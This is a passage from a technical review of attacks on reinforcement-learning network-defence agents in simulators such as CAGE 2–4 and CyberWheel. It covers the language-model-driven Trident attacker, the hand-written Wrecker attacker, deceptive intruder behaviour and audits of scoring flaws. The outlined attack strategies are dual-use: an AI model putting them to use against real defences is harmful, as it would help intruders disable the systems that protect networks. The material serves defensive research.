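| Grid | Agents see everything | Agents see two squares around them | Agents see one square around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | +286% | +72% | +12% |
| 10 × 10 | +111% | +54% | +23% |

A time limit probably explains much of why agents in these figures seem safer when they see less. Agents with a narrow view take longer to find food even without an attack, so an attack can add less time before the episode reaches the limit. On the smaller grid with a two-square view, the increase was exactly the same at the two highest attack settings, which suggests that every episode at those settings had run to the limit.

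Misalign relies on overlap between the agents' observations and became weaker as narrower views reduced that overlap. Hadamard doesn't use the overlap, and it matched or beat Misalign in the food-gathering tasks with restricted views.

### How much limited sight protects a victim

An attacker benefits from seeing more only if it would then act differently. Suppose the defender in the small office network restores a server after two alarms in a row, and an intruder wants it to restore a healthy one. If each noisy probe sets off an alarm 75% of the time, an intruder that probes at every step gets two alarms in a row after 3.1 steps on average. Seeing the alarms wouldn't make this any faster, since the intruder would keep probing either way. But an intruder hiding on the server would gain a lot from seeing the first alarm, because it could stop its activity before setting off a second.

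SUB-PLAY's blind prey resemble the noisy intruder. Their success shows that hiding information from an attacker doesn't reliably protect a victim, but it is weak evidence about attacks that depend on timing. Wolfpack used the full state to choose whom to attack and when, and it did more damage when it chose well. An intruder that sees only part of the state would probably lose some of that advantage.

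Being able to practise against the victim seems to matter more to an attacker than what it can observe during the attack. The compromised agent trained by Li and colleagues acted on its own observations, but it had learned with the full state. SUB-PLAY's prey learned from their rewards even when they saw no predators. Hiding alarms from an intruder during an attack may therefore achieve little if the intruder can practise beforehand against a copy of the network defender. Hadamard is an exception because it needs no practice, but its attacker must be able to alter what the agents observe.

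A defender that sees only its own part of the network can't be misled into a mistake by a teammate's strange behaviour elsewhere, unless it learns of that behaviour through a message. Its limited view also makes it unlikely to notice that the teammate is working for the attacker.

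## Simulated intrusions designed to beat network-defence agents

An intruder on a computer network can exploit a trained defender by choosing actions that the defender handles badly, much as the hostile players above did with their opponents. Several groups have tested this in network simulators since 2021. Their simulated intruders act on the network and never edit the defender's inputs directly.

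### Misleading a defender through ordinary activity

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), from the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, built FARLAND, a framework for training network defenders. They argue that intrusions designed to beat a defending agent are a more realistic threat than direct tampering with its observations. Those observations come from logs, databases and network traffic, which an organisation can protect with encryption and similar methods. They reason that an intruder powerful enough to rewrite them anyway would have little reason to start by attacking the defender's policy. This criticism applies to the poisoning experiments by Han and colleagues, in which the attacker falsified the state of each node directly.

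Although encryption protects a log on its way to the defender, it does not stop a compromised machine from writing a false log about itself. FARLAND's intruder can take full control of a machine and replace any program on it. It can thereby make a legitimate user's action fail, and the failure appears in the defender's data. With that much control over a machine, there is little difference between causing a false observation and editing one.

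To bias a defender through its own actions, an intruder must find the observation ô that would mislead the defender most, and then find actions likely to produce ô. For the second step, Molina-Markham and colleagues propose a probabilistic program that simulates the intruder's possible behaviour and assigns a probability to every choice. The program works backwards from ô to estimate p(x | ô), the probability of each course of action x given that the defender observes ô.

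Suppose, with invented numbers, that ô is a burst of traffic from one machine. Copying files produces this burst 60% of the time, and browsing a shared folder produces it 5% of the time. If the two actions are equally likely beforehand, p(x | ô) is 92% for copying files, so the intruder would copy files.

Molina-Markham and colleagues tested a simpler version of this attack on a network of ten machines and left the full version to future work. The intruder tries to steal a sensitive file. The defender receives counts of events on each machine, such as file transfers, remote logins, scans and failed requests. It can isolate a machine or move it to a honey network, a fake network that traps intruders. The defender earns more reward for trapping the intruder than for isolating it, and is penalised for disturbing uninvolved machines. An episode ends when the intruder steals a real or fake file,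 or after 100 steps.

The best defender's average reward approached 1 against an intruder that used only known attack techniques, because the defender learned to let the intruder "win" in the honey network. When the intruder also used actions that resembled those of normal users, a defender with the same learning algorithm and settings never found a suitable policy, and the intruder stole the real file in most episodes. The results appear only as curves, without exact figures.

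The intruder deceived the defender during training, so the experiment doesn't show that the same behaviour would fool a defender that had already been trained. The result may also have a simpler explanation than corrupted learning. If an intruder behaves enough like a normal user, the event counts may not contain enough information to tell the two apart, in which case no algorithm could learn to do so. Repeating the experiment with the same intruder but more detailed observations for the defender would help distinguish the two explanations.

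### A student project against a CAGE 2 defender

In *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Meijer (2024) attacked an already trained defender in the CAGE 2 challenge, which simulates a network of 13 machines. Meijer had trained the defender for four million steps against the challenge's two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. B-line starts with the network layout and goes straight to an important operational server, while Meander explores each part of the network before moving on.

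Meijer then froze the defender and trained an attacker against it. The attacker used only the simulator's ordinary red actions and had no access to the defender's parameters. It was first trained for 600,000 steps against a defender that took no action, and learned to shut down the server within 25 steps. But against the trained defender, it couldn't get beyond the first part of the network. After another two million steps of training against that defender, it performed much better, as the table shows. Each row covers 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

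| Attacker | Defender's average score | Attacker gained root access to the server | Server was never shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0% | 100% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Learned attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The learned attacker almost always gained control of the server but often failed to shut it down, mainly because the defender restored the server in the same step. When Meijer extended the episodes to 150 steps, the server survived in only 49.4% of them.

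When the attacker held a machine that could reach the server, it sometimes distracted the defender by escalating its privileges again on a less important machine it had taken earlier. The defender responded to that activity, which gave the attacker an extra step to advance.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from deception. The defender sets up decoy services, which the attacker had never encountered in early training, so training against any defender with decoys might have helped. Meijer didn't test the attacker against other defenders. The defender was also average, scoring close to the 12th-placed entry in the original challenge.

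### How Trident builds an attacker

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, attacked five defenders with a system that uses language models to devise the intruder's strategy. Their paper appeared in August 2026. Consulting a language model at every step of a 500-step episode would be very expensive, so Trident's models write a complete program before the episode starts, and the program then controls the intruder. One round of training works like this:

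1. The system takes the log of an earlier episode between a scripted intruder and a trained defender. A CAGE 4 log has about 110,000 characters on average. A parser keeps the important events and a sample of the rest, and a language model summarises them.
2. The Planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and proposes a strategy.
3. The Coder, another language model, turns the strategy into a program. If the program crashes in a quick test, the Coder can try to repair it, up to a limit of three attempts.
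4. The simulator runs the program against the defender, whose policy stays fixed, and a parser calculates a reward from the log.
5. Training adjusts the Planner according to the reward. The other language models don't change.

The Planner proposes eight strategies for each log, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares them with one another. The advantage of strategy i is

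Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

If seven strategies earn 10 points and one earns 18, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 2.6. The best strategy has an advantage of +2.6 and each of the others has −0.4, so training makes the Planner more likely to propose strategies like the best one.

In CAGE 4, the Planner earns 0.3 points each time the intruder gains root access, 0.2 for each successful Impact, 0.1 for each user-level access and 0.05 for each scan, plus a small bonus for efficiency. It loses 0.1 points for each failed exploit and 0.05 for each invalid action. A program that still crashes after the repairs receives −5. The Planner also loses 10 points each time a program tries to read information that the simulator hides from intruders, such as which services are decoys. The reward doesn't include the defender's score, but the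 two were closely related in CAGE 4, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.94.

In CAGE 4, Trident creates an intruder by rewriting the three parts of the standard red agent that choose machines, set the probability of each action and handle new observations. The rest of the standard agent carries out the individual steps. In one example, the generated program prioritises machines that the intruder already partly or fully controls, whereas the standard agent treats all machines alike.

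The Planner needed 2,400 practice episodes to reach the CAGE 4 results below, so a real intruder would probably have to practise on a copy of the defender.

### The defenders and the other attackers

Four of the defenders play CAGE 4:

- GNN represents the network as a graph and processes it with a graph neural network, which lets it work on layouts it has not seen before. Its designers also built KEEP.
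- HMARL3 and HMARL4 are versions of a hierarchical design. It divides defence into sub-tasks, and a master policy, either an expert's rule or a learned policy, coordinates them.
- MARL consists of five agents that each learn only from their own local observations.

The fifth defender works alone in CyberWheel, a simulator whose attack steps follow MITRE's catalogue of real intrusion techniques. The defender protects 15 machines and can earn positive rewards when the intruder attacks decoys.

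Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate Planner against each defender and compared the results with those of five other attackers. One was the scripted red agent that comes with each simulator. Three used Trident's pipeline with a Planner that had no training on the task: the same 7-billion-parameter model, that model with an instruction to reason step by step, and GPT-4o. The fifth was a conventional reinforcement-learning agent that chose one action at a time. It trained with PPO for four million steps against each defender, compared with 1.2 million for Trident in CAGE 4.

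The table gives the defenders' average scores, so lower scores mean more damage. The CAGE 4 results cover 500 episodes of 500 steps, and the CyberWheel results cover 188 episodes of 100 steps. Every attacker had three independent runs.

| Attacker | GNN | HMARL3 | HMARL4 | MARL | CyberWheel | Average loss in CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 | – |
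| GPT-4o as Planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 | 49% |
| Untrained Planner | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 | 183% |
| Untrained Planner, step-by-step reasoning | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 1,729 | 52% |
| Learned red agent (PPO) | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 | 36% |
| Trident | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 | 628% |

### Weak attackers and strong ones

Trident did more damage than any other attacker to GNN, MARL and both versions of HMARL, by a wide margin for GNN and MARL. Training the Planner clearly made the attacks more damaging, even though the comparison slightly favours the untrained Planners because their averages leave out programs that failed to run, while Trident's include them.

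The untrained Planner still did considerable harm, which suggests that the standard red agent is easy to improve on. GPT-4o did less harm, probably because Masukawa and colleagues developed their prompts around the smaller model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of what current frontier models could do.

Surprisingly, HMARL4 lost only 315 points against the learned red agent, a third of what it lost against the scripted one. A good learner should have done at least as well as the scripted agent, if only by imitating it. The theorem by Ma and colleagues doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will find the best attack on a fixed defender.

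One possible cause is that the learned agent chose from every combination of action and machine, including invalid ones that wasted a step. In CyberWheel, the same method did slightly more damage than Trident.

If the PPO agent had been the study's only adaptive attacker, HMARL4 would have looked safer against a learned attacker than against a scripted one. A good score against a learned attacker is therefore weak evidence that a defender is robust, unless that attacker is known to be strong.

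The defenders may be even more vulnerable than Trident's scores indicate. In a separate test against HMARL3, Masukawa and colleagues allowed the Coder only one attempt at each program. Two of the three runs produced weaker attackers than the full system, but the third cut the defender's score to −1,358 (a 924% loss), compared with −850 (a 541% loss) for the full system. The full system had therefore missed a much more damaging strategy.

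### What the 628% average measures

The main result of the Trident study is that Trident degrades the performance of the four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%. An earlier version of the abstract gave 522%. The calculation divides the points each defender loses when Trident replaces the scripted agent by the points it lost to the scripted agent, then averages the four percentages.

| Defender | Score against the scripted agent | Score against Trident | Additional points lost | Relative loss |
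|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | −202.34 | −2,083.68 | 1,881 | 930% |
| HMARL3 | −132.63 | −849.85 | 717 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | −940.87 | −2,241.72 | 1,301 | 138% |
| MARL | −171.09 | −1,716.73 | 1,546 | 903% |

HMARL4 has the lowest percentage, but it loses 584 more points than HMARL3, whose percentage is almost four times as high. The percentages are hard to compare because a perfect CAGE 4 score is zero, so the better a defender does against the scripted agent, the smaller the number its additional losses are divided by. A defender that lost only one point against the scripted agent would show a loss of 100,000% if it lost 1,000 more against Trident.

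Adding up the four defenders' points before dividing gives a loss of 376%. Both averages of these episodes show severe damage. The scores themselves are more informative, especially since HMARL3 has the best score under attack and HMARL4 the worst.

The results don't show how much of the damage comes from weaknesses specific to one defender. A policy that exploits the quirks of GNN might do little harm to MARL, while a generally better intruder would harm both. Running each trained attacker against the other defenders would distinguish these cases, but Masukawa and colleagues don't report such a test. To generate training logs, they also wrote variants of the standard red agent, some of which concentrate on the operational zones or on degrading services, but they don't include these variants in the comparison. The audit in the next chapter tests a hand-written adversary of this kind.

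In CyberWheel, the defender's score fell by 99%, from 4,575 to 36, against Trident's intruder. However, the defender normally earns a large part of its score when an intruder keeps attacking decoys. Trident's intruder learned to abandon machines on which its attacks repeatedly failed, which are often decoys. An intruder that did nothing would presumably also deprive the defender of those points. The score therefore shows that the decoys stopped working, but the number of real servers the intruder disrupted would be a better measure of the harm.

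Masukawa and colleagues ran into the same problem during training. The simulator rewarded both the intruder and the defender whenever the intruder hit a decoy, so their rewards rose together. To stop this, the researchers penalised the intruder 0.5 points for each decoy it attacked.

### Training defenders against more varied attackers

One response to these attacks is to train defenders against a wider range of opponents. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tried a modest version of this in *Beyond CAGE*, choosing at random between the B-line and Meander attackers at the start of each CAGE 2 training episode. They also combined several defenders into ensembles that voted on each action. The largest, with 37 models, came second in the challenge. All of their defenders still did worse against an unfamiliar attack strategy, even though it was less efficient than the ones used in training.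 Two scripted attackers apparently offer too little variety for a defender to learn a general approach.

Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021), in *Network Defense is Not a Game*, propose training and testing defenders on a distribution of environments that vary in the intruder's techniques, the users' behaviour, the network and the defender's goals. They add that the range of attackers needs limits, because a defender couldn't learn to handle arbitrary behaviour. A designer must therefore decide in advance which attackers are plausible, and good average performance over that range doesn't protect against an intruder who looks for the worst case.

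Co-evolution, in which attackers and defenders keep training against each other, relies less on the designer's foresight. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks and colleagues recommend it based on a workshop with 25 experts in November 2025, not on experimental results. They accept fixed attackers for debugging and early experiments, but want simulators to support attackers that change strategy and adapt, including ones built on language models.

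There is some experimental support for training attackers and defenders together. Kunz and colleagues did this in another simulator in 2022, and the defenders learned to reduce the attackers' progress significantly. But one of the Go programs tested by Tseng and colleagues was trained in this way and still lost to a new attacker. Masukawa and colleagues suggest using Trident's attackers to train better defenders, but haven't yet done so.

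### Adapting to new attacker actions

A defender may also face techniques that didn't exist when it was trained. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (October 2026), Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos gave the CAGE 2 attacker two new abilities. It can flood a machine with traffic (denial of service), or use a stealthy exploit that the defender's routine monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

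No existing attacker used these abilities, so Potteiger and colleagues trained one before adapting the defender to it. CAGE 2's own reward gives an attacker little guidance on how to reach the operational server. They therefore used a reward behaviour tree, which divides the attack into stages and rewards progress through them. When flooding is available, the attacker must first flood at least three machines. It then moves from the users' machines to the enterprise servers, then to the operational server, and finally keeps that server's service down. The attacker also receives its current stage as an input.

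The defenders under attack were CardiffUni, which won the CAGE 2 challenge, and a version of KEEP. The table shows the percentage of time steps on which the attacker disrupted the operational server. The B-line and Meander attackers never disrupted the server against either defender.

| New abilities | CardiffUni, CAGE 2 reward | CardiffUni, staged reward | KEEP, CAGE 2 reward | KEEP, staged reward |
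|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Denial of service | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| Stealthy exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| Both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

The first row is the most surprising because CardiffUni loses control of the server for most of the episode even though the attacker has no new abilities. CardiffUni uses a rule to choose between one policy for B-line and one for Meander, so it may have no suitable policy for an attacker that resembles neither. KEEP fully withstands the attack in the original scenario, but not when the attacker can use the new abilities.

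The staged reward also affects how safe the defenders appear. If the attacker had learned from CAGE 2's own reward, CardiffUni would have seemed almost secure in three of the four scenarios. As with HMARL4, an attack existed, but the weaker attacker failed to find it.

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. They left out CardiffUni because its rule for choosing policies didn't fit their training method. The next table gives KEEP's score against the learned attacker, followed by the percentage of steps on which that attacker disrupted the server.

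| New abilities | Original KEEP | Adapted KEEP |
|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 / 0% | −35.9 / 0% |
| Denial of service | −392.4 / 43% | −21.3 / 0% |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 / 71% | −55.2 / 8% |
| Both | −894.1 / 63% | −39.7 / 0% |

Adaptation almost eliminated the disruption and did little harm to performance against the older attackers. KEEP's score fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9 against B-line, and from −16.8 to between −18.8 and −21.7 against Meander.

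These are good results against a known opponent. Potteiger and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the adapted defender, which is the test that the improved Go programs failed. The defender's owner must also know about a new technique and simulate it before retraining can begin. The method could shorten the time a defender is vulnerable, but it can't help against the first intruder to use a technique.

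### Drones that defend their own communication network

In CAGE 3, the defenders depend on the network under attack. Eighteen drones provide communications for people on the ground, and all of them left the factory with hidden malware. From time to time, the malware activates on a drone and takes control from the drone's defending (blue) agent. It can then break into neighbouring drones, flood others with traffic, and block or intercept messages. Blue agents can remove a partial infection from their own drone, retake another drone, and block or unblock traffic. Each agent can also broadcast a 16-bit message to nearby drones at every step.

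Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023), in *Canaries and Whistles*, compared learned defenders with a set of hand-written rules. Under the rules, every healthy drone regularly broadcasts its own number as a signal called a canary. When a drone goes silent, its neighbours conclude that the malware has taken it over. They try to block and retake it, and they broadcast its number as a warning, called a whistle, which other drones pass on. Two drone numbers take up ten bits and the type of warning takes one more, so the message fits easily.

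Scores range from −9,000 to 0, and each figure in the table is an average over 1,000 episodes.

| Defence | Average score |
|---|---|
| Malware switched off | −355 |
| No defence | −8,292 |
| 18 learned agents without messages | −7,618 |
| 18 learned agents with messages | −6,745 |
| 18 rule-based agents | −1,578 |
| 7 rule-based and 11 learned agents | −1,488 |

Messages helped the learned agents, but the rules did far better. Hicks and colleagues point out that the standard observations don't let a learned agent keep track of its neighbours from one step to the next, so it can't notice that one has gone silent. Adding this information to the observations raised the score of the agents without messages to −6,884, still far below the rules' score.

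The best team mixed learned and rule-based agents. The learned agents trained alongside rule-based teammates, which the designers gradually replaced with more learned agents. The team's 90-point lead is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is probably real. But Hicks and colleagues picked the best of many possible mixtures, which makes the lead look somewhat larger than it would be in a new test.

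The malware disrupts the users' traffic, but none of its strategies forges or alters the agents' own broadcasts. The rules depend on those broadcasts being genuine. They treat silence as proof of infection, so malware that kept sending canaries from a captured drone could hide the takeover. False whistles could lead the defenders to block healthy drones or waste bandwidth on retaking them. The scores therefore show how well the drones cope with malware that doesn't tamper with their warning system.

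### The untested channel in CAGE 4

Trident also does not attack the defenders' messages directly. The CAGE 4 red agent has nine kinds of action for finding, exploiting and disrupting machines, and none of them reads or changes a message. An intruder limited to these actions can affect the messages only by causing events that a defender then reports to its teammates.

None of the experiments in this chapter alters the messages between CAGE 4 defenders, so they don't measure how much false messages would worsen the large losses under Trident. To measure that, researchers would have to add a message attack to the simulator and choose defenders that use the channel. KEEP doesn't use it, and Trident's MARL defender learned from local observations alone. A useful comparison would run the same intruder with genuine messages, no messages and false messages.

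## Audits of how network-defence agents are tested

Several results in the previous chapter depended on how the simulator calculates scores. Of two 2026 audits of such tests, one reviews the methods of 66 published studies, and the other reruns the two best-documented CAGE 4 defenders and checks what makes up their scores.

### Common flaws in 66 studies

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, checked papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 methodological pitfalls. They began with 1,603 search results and kept papers on the topic that had appeared at a leading venue or averaged more than ten citations a year. Two reviewers read each of the remaining 66 papers and rated every pitfall as present, partly present or absent. The reviewers agreed on 81.5% of the ratings, settled the rest by discussion, and chose the milder rating when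 the evidence was ambiguous.

Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, including those only partly present. The published percentages imply about three fully present pitfalls per paper.

Only seven of the papers are about autonomous network defence. Most of the others cover tasks such as detecting intrusions, disguising malware or finding flaws in websites. McFadden and colleagues also left out multi-agent systems, which they consider a separate field, so their percentages don't apply to CAGE 4 teams.

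Three of the pitfalls bear directly on robustness:

| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring partial observability | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Ignoring changing conditions, such as an attacker that adapts | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| Assumptions that a real deployment could not meet | 15.2% | 13.6% |

A study has the first pitfall if its task hides part of the true state and the agent has no memory, record of recent observations or other means of coping with that. A defender in the small office network that acted only on the latest alarm would be an example. Eight papers acknowledged the problem but did not address it.

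To measure the effect, McFadden and colleagues used Link, an agent that writes test inputs to find flaws in websites. Link's original design gave the agent the same observation for several inputs. Giving these inputs distinct observations raised the share of flaws it found from 75.2% to 85.3%. The experiment is weak evidence about how much partial observability helps an attacker, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably (59% to 91% and 77% to 94%) and the agent had no opponent.

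The second pitfall includes using fixed attackers and ignoring changes in software, users and network layout. The review gives no separate figure for fixed attackers, but it identifies changes in other actors' behaviour as the ones papers most often ignored.

The third pitfall was the least common of the 11. Examples include a defender that needs perfect knowledge of the network or a constant supply of correctly labelled data. Attack studies such as Wolfpack can make similar assumptions about what an attacker sees and controls.

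### Turn order and unfamiliar attackers

In most network simulators, the attacker and defender take turns in a fixed order, which real intruders don't do. McFadden and colleagues tested how much this matters in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2. The table gives the defender's average score, where zero is the best possible score.

| Order during training | Tested with red first | Tested with blue first | Tested in random order |
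|---|---|---|---|
| Red first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Blue first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

A defender that moved first in training lost four times as many points when it had to move second, although the attacker had gained no new abilities. Training with a random move order reduced this weakness, but a defender trained with the attacker moving first did even better in tests with a random move order.

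It is unclear which row describes the standard simulator, because blue acts first in the original order according to the description of the experiment, but red acts first according to the paper's appendix.

A second experiment varied the attacker, using CAGE 2's two scripted intruders:

| Attacker during training | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
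| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against both attackers did better than one that had never faced the attacker in the test, but worse than the specialist for that attacker. Against the mixture, it scored only 1.2 points higher than the B-line specialist, well within the margin of error. Neither attacker adapts to the defender, so the experiment tests how defenders cope with an unfamiliar attacker, which is easier than facing one that looks for weaknesses.

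### Orders that the simulator discards

Rice and colleagues published their CAGE 4 audit in November 2026. They chose KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the hierarchical defender whose master policy is an expert's rule, because these are the two CAGE 4 defenders with public code and trained policies. Four earlier entries had beaten KEEP in the competition, but none released its code or trained policies.

| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | 95% interval |
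|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Both published scores are reproducible, but part of what they measure has little to do with keeping intruders out.

If a CAGE 4 defender gives another order while busy, for example during the five steps of a Restore, the simulator discards the order without an error message and records that the agent did nothing on that step. If the discarded order was a Restore, the team still loses one point. A defender that orders a Restore on five consecutive steps therefore restores one machine and loses five points for its team.

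Agents are required to wait until an action is complete, and the simulator's maintainers consider the discarding intentional. However, the documented observation omits the busy flag, which shows whether an action is still running, so an agent that relies on this observation has to keep track of the time itself. KEEP and H-MARL each get the flag in another way.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect by switching off each defender's check of the flag:

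| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Additional points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

H-MARL carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes with and without the check, so the network was equally well defended, but the score was twice as bad with the check. The difference came from the penalty for discarded Restores, which also explains essentially all of KEEP's loss. Without their checks, the two defenders would be 4.49 points apart instead of 50.89.

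Even with the checks on, the charge for Restores makes up 41.4% of the points KEEP loses and 27.3% of those H-MARL loses. Some charge is reasonable, since a machine is out of service while the defender restores it. But 40 of the 51 points between the two scores come from KEEP ordering 77 Restores per episode while H-MARL orders 37.

Discarded orders can also distort conclusions about security. Rice and colleagues built a simple supervisor that sees which machines are compromised and orders the defenders to restore them. At first it gave orders whether or not a defender was busy, and only 60.5% of its orders to KEEP and 35.8% of those to H-MARL took effect. Under a strong attacker, it recovered 48.7% of the extra points KEEP lost because of the attack but only 14.0% of those H-MARL lost, which made H-MARL seem much harder to supervise. When the supervisor waited for each defender to become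 free, the figures rose to 67.3% and 58.7%, and most of the difference disappeared.

The simulator treats attackers the same way. The standard red agent waits for its actions to finish, but a learned attacker that gives an order at every step would lose many of those orders. If the conventional learned attacker in the Trident study did not wait for its actions to finish, this could be another reason for its weak results.

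The audit covers one simulator and two defenders. The problem can't arise in CAGE 2, where every action takes a single step.

### How two identical policies can appear to differ

KEEP's policy assigns each action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The competition's evaluation script fixes the random numbers for the network and the events on it, but not for the policy. The same defender therefore gets different scores when it is run twice on the same 100 episodes.

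Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on the same episodes with four sets of random numbers for the policy. Within an episode, the score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The differences between episodes had a standard deviation of only 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from the policy's own random choices, including how the attacker and users then react to them, is

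59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%.

The 95% interval for this share is wide (71.6% to 99.8%) because a few episodes vary far more than the rest. Without the five most variable episodes, the share is 72.0%. For H-MARL it is 83.1%.

A score from a single run can be misleading. KEEP's four runs scored −183.51, −187.32, −196.09 and −198.44, which average to the reproduced score of −191.34. If a researcher used the last run as the baseline and presented the first as an improved defender, the new defender would appear to have gained 14.9 points, three times the gap between first and second place in the CAGE 4 competition.

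A margin of error would reveal the problem. The scores in the two runs have standard deviations of 49.40 and 83.33 points per episode, so the standard error of the difference is

√(49.40² / 100 + 83.33² / 100) = 9.7.

The 95% interval for the improvement then runs from about −4 to 34 points, so it includes zero. Comparing the runs episode by episode also helps, since the better run was ahead in only 52 of the 100 episodes. But this comparison can mislead too. In another pair of runs with the same policy, one was ahead in 66 episodes, which would be significant under a standard statistical test.

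The competition's top two entries were 4.65 points apart, and the official evaluation uses 100 episodes. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, each entry would need about 1,400 episodes for a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Other choices affect the score even more. If KEEP always takes its most probable action instead of choosing at random, its score drops to −552.22. Retraining also produces very different defenders. Rice and colleagues repaired several faults in KEEP's training program, including one that had limited training to a single network layout, then trained the defender three times and got final scores of −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97.

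### A stronger attacker without any learning

To test the defenders under more pressure, Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker, Wrecker, by hand, without automated search or a language model. Wrecker has the same actions as the standard red agent but chooses them with different probabilities. The table shows the main changes, which apply when the attacker has not yet searched the surrounding part of the network for other machines.

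| Red's position on a machine | Action | Standard agent | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which services it runs | Exploit a service | 50% | 80% |
| Has user-level access | Escalate to root | 50% | 90% |
| Has root access | Search for other machines | 50% | 5% |
| Has root access | Impact | 25% | 55% |
| Has root access | Degrade services | 25% | 40% |

The standard agent picks its next machine at random, while Wrecker gives 64% of the weight to machines where it already has root access. Wrecker therefore spends much of its time doing further damage to machines it controls.

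KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1115.65, and H-MARL's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. Both defenders lost about six times as many points as they did against the standard agent.

The audit includes several weaker versions of Wrecker, which make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes:

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | −187.32 |
| Wrecker's action probabilities, random choice of machine | −316.62 |
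| The same, with 4% of the weight on machines held at root | −325.11 |
| 16% | −539.17 |
| 32% | −773.08 |
| 48% | −928.16 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1115.65 |

KEEP lost 129 points under the new action probabilities and another 799 when the attacking agent also returned to captured machines. The standard attacking agent is a weak test mainly because it spreads its effort across the network and rarely makes full use of the machines it has taken.

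A different hand-written attacker isn't necessarily stronger, however. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers from the Trident project, several of which concentrate on particular zones. KEEP did better against seven than against the standard attacker, and only slightly worse against the eighth.

### Wrecker and Trident compared

Two of the defenders that Masukawa and colleagues attacked with Trident correspond to those in the audit, since their GNN is a retrained KEEP and their HMARL3 is H-MARL Expert. The two studies differ in several ways:

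| | Wrecker | Trident |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP's score under attack | −1115.65 | −2083.68 |
| H-MARL's score under attack | −842.76 | −849.85 |
| Version of KEEP | Released policy | Retrained by Masukawa and colleagues |
| Attacker | The same for both defenders | Trained separately against each |
| Practice against the defender | None | 2,400 episodes |
| Test | 100 episodes, one run | 500 episodes, three runs |

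Compared with the standard agent in the same study, Wrecker reduced KEEP's score by an additional 928 points, about half of Trident's 1,881. The additional reductions for H-MARL were nearly equal, at 706 points for Wrecker and 717 for Trident. The table gives H-MARL's best score from six runs against Wrecker. Its average over those runs was −883.09, slightly worse than its score against Trident.

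Much of the damage therefore requires neither a trained attacker nor a copy of the defender to practise on, which makes the weakness more worrying than it appeared from Trident's results alone. An intruder could do much of the harm by staying on the machines it has captured and continuing to disrupt them. However, Wrecker's designers knew how the simulator awards points, and a real intruder may have aims other than the disruption that CAGE 4 penalises.

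It is less certain how much learning added against KEEP. The remaining gap of about 950 points could come from Trident's training against that defender, but the retrained KEEP may also have been more fragile than the released version. The two versions score about the same against the standard agent, but that is weak evidence of how they compare under a stronger attack. Running both attackers against the same trained policies, on the same episodes, would show how much learning added.

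The comparison also doesn't show that simple attackers are as good as learned ones, since one run of the simplified Trident did far more damage to H-MARL than Wrecker did. And Wrecker benefits from Trident's design, because Rice and colleagues wrote it in the format that Trident's planner uses, which already identifies the settings worth changing.

### Five published comparisons

Rice and colleagues then examined the final CAGE 4 leaderboard and the four papers from 2026 that compare a new defender or attacker with KEEP or H-MARL. They looked for four details: which trained policy produced each score, how the evaluation sampled episodes and how much the scores varied, what was scored and on which scenario, and which attacker the defenders faced. None of the five sources includes all four.

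The leaderboard lists one average per entry, with no margin of error. Its evaluation script also sums the rewards that each entry's own code reports, so that code could in principle alter the score.

HC-MARL, a hierarchical defender, uses seven agents, but the challenge defines five, so its scores come from a different scenario than its rivals' scores. Its paper reports a loss of 146.2 points for one version and, in a separate table, about 230 Restores per episode. With a penalty of one point each, the Restores alone would exceed the reported loss. Either the reported score leaves out this penalty, or the scored runs used far fewer Restores.

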